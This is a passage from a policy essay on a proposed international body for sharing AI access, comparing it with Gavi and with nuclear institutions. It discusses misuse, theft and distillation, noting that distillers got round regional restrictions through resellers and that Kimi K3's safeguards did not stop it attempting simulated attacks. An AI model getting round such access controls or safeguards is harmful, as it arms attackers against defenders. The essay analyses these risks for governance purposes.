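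This is a better model than Gavi for helping countries use AI, which Ho and colleagues expect to be the hardest part of the Collaborative's job. One country may need recordings in its main languages, and another may need a reliable connection for rural clinics. A central buyer would struggle to know what each country needs, and could not get a bulk discount on training nurses.

The Global Fund is also short of money. At its summit in November 2025, donors pledged $11.34 billion towards a target of $18 billion, though some had yet to announce their contributions. The previous round raised $15.7 billion.

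### A Gavi for computing power

In a draft written between September 2024 and February 2025, ITS Rio proposes applying Gavi's methods to computing power instead of finished models. Its Alliance for Compute Power would pool money from governments, companies and foundations, and set up regional hubs offering computers and training. Members would pay a larger share as their economies grew. The draft cites a UN estimate that a company in the Global South would have to spend $70 million on a three-month training run for a large language model.

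Hubs would give local developers more freedom to choose what to build than an API contract or a donated model does. They would also help developers adapt open models, which costs far less than training a large one from scratch. But the draft gives no budget and does not explain how the alliance would get chips that richer buyers also want.

The paper's proposal for "compute bonds" needs more thought. Gavi's bonds fund vaccinations earlier, and the benefit lasts, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. If donors took 15 years to repay a bond, they would spend most of that time paying for chips the hubs had already replaced. Shorter bonds would avoid this but raise less money up front.

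### The nuclear fuel bank

Most nuclear reactors run on low-enriched uranium. A country that fears losing its supply may build its own enrichment plant, which can also produce material for bombs. The IAEA created its fuel bank to give countries less reason to build these plants.

The bank is in Kazakhstan and received its stock in late 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to run one large reactor for three years. Donors, including the United States and the European Union, gave about $150 million to buy the fuel and cover running costs for 20 years. The largest contribution was $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity, with money from the investor Warren Buffett.

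An IAEA member can buy fuel from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get any elsewhere. It must accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material and have no unresolved compliance problems. It pays the market price in advance so that the bank can restock.

No country is known to have drawn on the bank. That could mean the bank reassures people, or that the commercial market works well enough without it. It has not persuaded every country to give up enrichment, as Iran's programme shows.

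A backup open-weight model would make the Collaborative a supplier of last resort too. But the model would need regular replacement, unlike uranium, which keeps for decades in a sealed cylinder. A usable reserve also needs enough computing power for a sudden rush of users, and idle machines are expensive.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The Atomic Development Authority was a far more ambitious idea. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others, reported to the US government on how to prevent a nuclear arms race. The committee thought inspections alone would fail, because a government running its own enrichment plants could always divert material to bombs.

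They proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity itself, including enriching uranium and producing plutonium. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors. No government would have a legitimate reason to run an enrichment plant, so discovering a national enrichment plant would be a clear warning. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

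The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. He added that violators should be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first. It also objected to losing its veto and to letting a body with a Western majority own part of its industry. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about whether either side seriously wanted a deal.

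The disagreement over timing would also be hard to avoid with AI. The leading country would want proof that controls worked before giving up its lead, while a rival would be reluctant to accept controls that kept it in second place. Conditions in 1946 were in some ways easier, since only one country had the bomb and its government owned the whole programme, whereas private companies own the leading AI models.

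The Collaborative would require less of its members than the Authority, because Ho and colleagues do not propose to ban anyone else from developing AI. That makes it easier to set up, but without the ban that was supposed to make the Authority effective, the Collaborative could not stop others from racing.

### Where the comparisons break down

Three doses of a vaccine at $3.50 each give a child lasting protection for a one-time cost of $10.50. Heavy use of an open-weight model, at the prices given earlier, costs $45 a month, or $540 a year, for as long as the user needs it. If the Collaborative succeeded in attracting users, its bills would rise every month, and its donors would have to keep paying indefinitely.

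Long contracts are also riskier for AI than for vaccines. Gavi could agree a ten-year price because a pneumococcal vaccine does the same job in its tenth year as in its first. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, and at that rate it would fall 100,000-fold over ten years. The Collaborative would therefore need short contracts with frequent price reviews. These would give suppliers less certainty, which is one of the main reasons to want a large buyer.

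Gavi worries mainly about the next delivery, because a vaccine dose can't be taken back once it has been given. A company or government can end API access in an afternoon, so the Collaborative would have to worry about people losing services they were already using.

The most important difference is that vaccines are not dual-use in any serious sense. If a shipment of pneumococcal vaccine goes astray, the worst outcome is that some children go unvaccinated. A capable AI model can help attackers as well as doctors, so the Collaborative would need safeguards against copying and misuse that Gavi has never needed. The nuclear bodies also had to guard against misuse, but inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material. The fuel bank can also supply low-enriched uranium, which nobody can make into a bomb without further enrichment. A general-purpose model has no similarly clear line between safe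 and dangerous uses.

The health funds are therefore useful models for spreading beneficial technology, and the nuclear bodies are useful models for giving a coalition controlled access to powerful AI. Gavi chooses recipients mainly by income, while the fuel bank chooses them by whether a government has kept its promises. Gavi has paid for vaccines for children in North Korea, which left the IAEA in 1994 and could not get fuel from the bank.

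A single Collaborative would have to apply both tests. If it used AI access to reward governments that accept limits on military AI, as Ho and colleagues suggest, it would also have to withhold access from governments that reject or break those limits. A clinic could then lose its translation service because its country's defence ministry had broken an agreement. The Collaborative could prevent this by separating ordinary services for clinics and schools from the powerful models it offered as a reward. Each would have its own rules and probably its own board, so the Collaborative would be close to being two institutions.

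## Could it widen access without spreading dangerous capabilities?

The risk of spreading dangerous capabilities comes mainly from the powerful models that the Collaborative might offer to a coalition of states. Offering them is the more speculative of its two aims. A clinic's translation service could do little harm if misused.

### Why share powerful AI?

Ho and colleagues hope to use access to advanced AI to reward countries that agree to regulate AI or limit its military use. Such agreements are hard to reach because every country benefits when the others are careful but would rather avoid the burden itself. Dennis and colleagues compare this kind of bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. But access works as a reward only if countries can't get similar models elsewhere, and open-weight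 models are only months behind the most advanced ones. Access would also offer little to the United States and China, which already have advanced models and whose military AI matters most.

A neutral coalition with strong AI might also calm competition between the great powers, since a government that expects to have good AI whatever happens has less reason to cut corners on safety to win. However, Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggesting that some kinds of sharing could intensify a race. (Trager and Dafoe also helped write the Collaborative proposal.) For example, a country that thinks it has a 2% chance of catching the leader might not try, but it might join the race if shared technology raised that chance to 20%. Sharing weights and training methods would be more likely to have this effect than sharing API access, because a country can build on them.

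Defence is the most convincing use of the Collaborative's models. They could repair software flaws, detect disinformation, and help spot misuse of other AI systems and monitor compliance with AI rules. Rivals sometimes share protective technology. For example, the United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions.

A model that can find a flaw in a power station's software for an engineer can also find it for an attacker. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that systems strong enough for protective work may pose an exceptional risk of misuse, because developers will probably build them from highly capable general-purpose models. A weaker model would be safer to share, but it would miss flaws that a well-equipped attacker could find.

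The Collaborative could partly avoid this problem by sharing software fixes instead of the model. A small team could run the model in one secure place and send the fixes to every country that uses the software. Members would have to let the team inspect their systems, and they would have to install fixes quickly because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects. Members would also have no direct control over powerful AI, which wider access was supposed to give them.

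### Misuse and theft

Dangerous capabilities could spread from the Collaborative through misuse by approved users, theft, or imitation.

An approved user might ask a model for help with a cyberattack, and an approved government might use it to watch its own citizens. Ordinary API access would add little to these risks, because AI companies already serve most countries. The Collaborative would increase them more if it persuaded companies to relax their safeguards for its members, or brought in many users who speak languages in which safeguards are easier to bypass.

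The main protection is structured access, which lets people use a model, with limits on who may do what, without giving them its weights. The provider can check who its users are, block some requests and close accounts. But it would be harder to suspend a government than an ordinary customer, especially if that government funded the Collaborative or sat on its board. Ministries might also object to a foreign company keeping records of their questions.

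The Collaborative would create a new risk of theft only if it held model weights, since every site with a copy would be another target. If thieves had a 2% chance of success at any one site each year, ten sites would give them an 18% chance each year of stealing at least one copy, which is all they need. The Collaborative should therefore keep weights at very few sites and let members use the models remotely.

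Staff could also leave with knowledge of how a model was built. For their proposed AI Safety Project, Ho and colleagues suggest dividing up sensitive information and reviewing research internally. They note that researchers can design many safety tests with only API access. Research into a model's inner workings needs the weights, but may not need those of the latest model.

### Imitation and the dispute over distillation

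In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Distillation can transfer selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model does.

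In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The US agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens, partly by sharing premium subscriptions among developers and partly through resellers that helped them get around regional restrictions. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and government testers evaluated K3 in July, so Moonshot would have done this in less than two months.

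China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that distillation is a common and neutral technique and that some US companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry rejected the accusations as well (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

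People also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The agencies' account lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

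Even if the agencies exaggerate, distillation is cheap enough to be a concern for the Collaborative. At Fable 5's June price of $50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens cost $50,000, so a company that can afford to train a large model hardly needs a subsidy. It would benefit more from hiding among the Collaborative's users. If 10,000 clinicians each generated 200,000 tokens a month, the total would be 2 billion tokens, and a distillation campaign could go unnoticed in that traffic if nobody checked individual accounts.

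The US agencies recommend that companies look for unusual use, share information about it, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Collaborative could help with detection by limiting each user's tokens and confirming that a real clinic or school is behind each account. But altered answers would be dangerous in a health service, because a wrongly suspected doctor might unknowingly get bad advice. The Collaborative should instead require its suppliers to block suspicious accounts openly.

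### Which restrictions would help?

Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative to have a clear mandate, so that members understand from the start how dangerous future models could be and what this would mean for sharing them. Otherwise, a government that had helped pay for a model might feel cheated if the Collaborative refused to hand over the weights. A mandate would make restrictions easier to defend, but the Collaborative would still need a way to enforce them.

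They also suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or requiring members to join a governance regime. Exclusion would only partly work. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main AI services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Yet Chinese military researchers have trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Exclusion could still prevent a government from getting model weights or using models with fewer safeguards. But many likely donors want military AI too, so members would struggle to agree on whom to exclude.

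Tiered release gives a new model to a few vetted users first and to others later, so defenders have time to prepare. Z.ai used a version of this in the summer of 2026, when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is not long for a hospital or water company that has to test a software fix before installing it. The Collaborative could ask for longer delays and get its members' security teams into the first group.

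Narrow applications avoid much of the risk of spreading dangerous capabilities. A model that only recognises diseased cassava leaves can't write malicious software. Dennis and colleagues recommend immediate support for tools for health, farming and public services. But in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) warn that narrow models that predict how pathogens interact with their hosts could help someone develop biological weapons, and may be cheap to train. Narrow tools would also do little for a coalition that wants to find new kinds of software flaws.

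### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

A developer can also try to remove a dangerous skill from a general model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice environments but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to extend the limits of what AI could do in cyberattacks.

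Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and it measured the effect on a test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's competing open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

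The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over K3. K3.1 Pro still improved by 48 percentage points, and would have improved by 57 without the cuts. Much of the remaining skill probably came from getting better at programming in general, which is also what makes the model useful. On one coding test it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

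Moonshot achieved its limited aim, since at least one other open model scored higher. But it still gave anyone who downloads the weights a very capable hacking tool, and a skilled user could try to retrain the model on the knowledge that was filtered out. Filtering could be more effective for the Collaborative if it kept the model behind an API, where the provider can also block requests and watch for misuse.

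Governments may not leave such decisions to developers. In the same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that help find software flaws. A Collaborative that wanted to share such tools for defence might need permission from the Chinese government as well as the US government.

### Would dangerous capabilities spread anyway?

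Careful sharing may still matter as AI capabilities spread, because wider access doesn't give everyone the same capabilities. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training a model to a given level. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017, but $5 by 2021. More people can therefore afford any given capability over time, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let the biggest spenders get more for their money.

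The table's example is a dangerous capability that costs $1 billion to train today. It assumes that the cost falls tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite.

| Years from now | Cost of training a model with this capability | Training that $1 billion buys, valued at today's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | $100 billion |
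| 6 | $1 million | $1 trillion |

After six years, a small company could afford the capability, but a leader that still spent $1 billion would be far ahead. Leaders have also tended to increase their spending. But in the basic model, developers can use only what they train themselves, so distillation and open-weight releases would spread the capability faster than the table shows.

The leaders' advantage gives everyone else some time to prepare. Companies can repair software and governments can tighten controls on goods such as laboratory equipment between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period and warn developers not to shorten it, especially by publishing model weights.

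For hacking, the critical period seems to last months. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 failed all 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models succeeded on 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

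The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness, which would fit the view that imitation transfers some skills better than others. But the gap may not last. By October, K3.1 Pro had scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own test, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes open models as quickly following the path that closed models set.

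The Collaborative would mostly bring dangers forward by some months, since others would develop the same capabilities anyway. That limits the added risk, but a few months can matter a great deal if attackers get a tool before defenders have repaired the flaws it finds. Each new frontier model also starts another critical period, so a Collaborative that always shared the newest weights would keep creating the same risk. In some fields, defenders may never catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

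The Collaborative could avoid most of the added risk by sharing a model's weights only when equally dangerous models were already available to download, and offering newer models only through an API. Clinics and schools would lose very little, but a coalition that wanted its own copy of the newest model would lose much more, because that copy would be most useful for defence during the critical period.

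### Could safeguards become coercion?

Many of these restrictions would give the countries that supply AI more power over those that receive it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have reached poorer countries, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. A supplier could also offer generous access at first, then threaten to withdraw the model once a country's hospitals and tax offices depended on it, unless the country changed its policies. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users within days of a model's release, though it did not make that kind of threat.

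Safety rules can create lasting inequality even when they are sincerely meant. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons, while promising them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five agreed to pursue disarmament but still have their weapons. Non-nuclear states accepted the restrictions to improve global security, but the inequality has become more contentious over time. The Collaborative would invite the same objection to unequal rules if it made poorer members limit military AI while the United States and China continued to build it.

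Poorer countries have reason to want safeguards, however. They have fewer resources to respond to a cyberattack or an engineered disease, so misuse of AI could hurt them more. Suppliers might also refuse to share powerful models without conditions. These are good reasons to check that a hospital is not reselling its account, but they do not justify every condition a supplier might want. A ban on developing competing models, or a requirement to use the supplier's cloud service, could mainly keep the recipient dependent.

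Dennis and colleagues want recipient countries to help design the rules and suppliers to make credible commitments. Many countries now have little influence. In a UN sample of major recent AI governance agreements made outside the UN, the G7 countries were parties to all and 118 countries were parties to none. The Collaborative could give recipients board seats, as Gavi does, and a vote on access conditions and suspensions. It could also require notice and a right of appeal before a suspension, except in emergencies, and keep ordinary health and education services running during a dispute.

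Voting rights would give recipients little influence if a supplier could leave at will. A tested backup model would give them more bargaining power, even if they never switched to it, because threats to withdraw access would be less effective.
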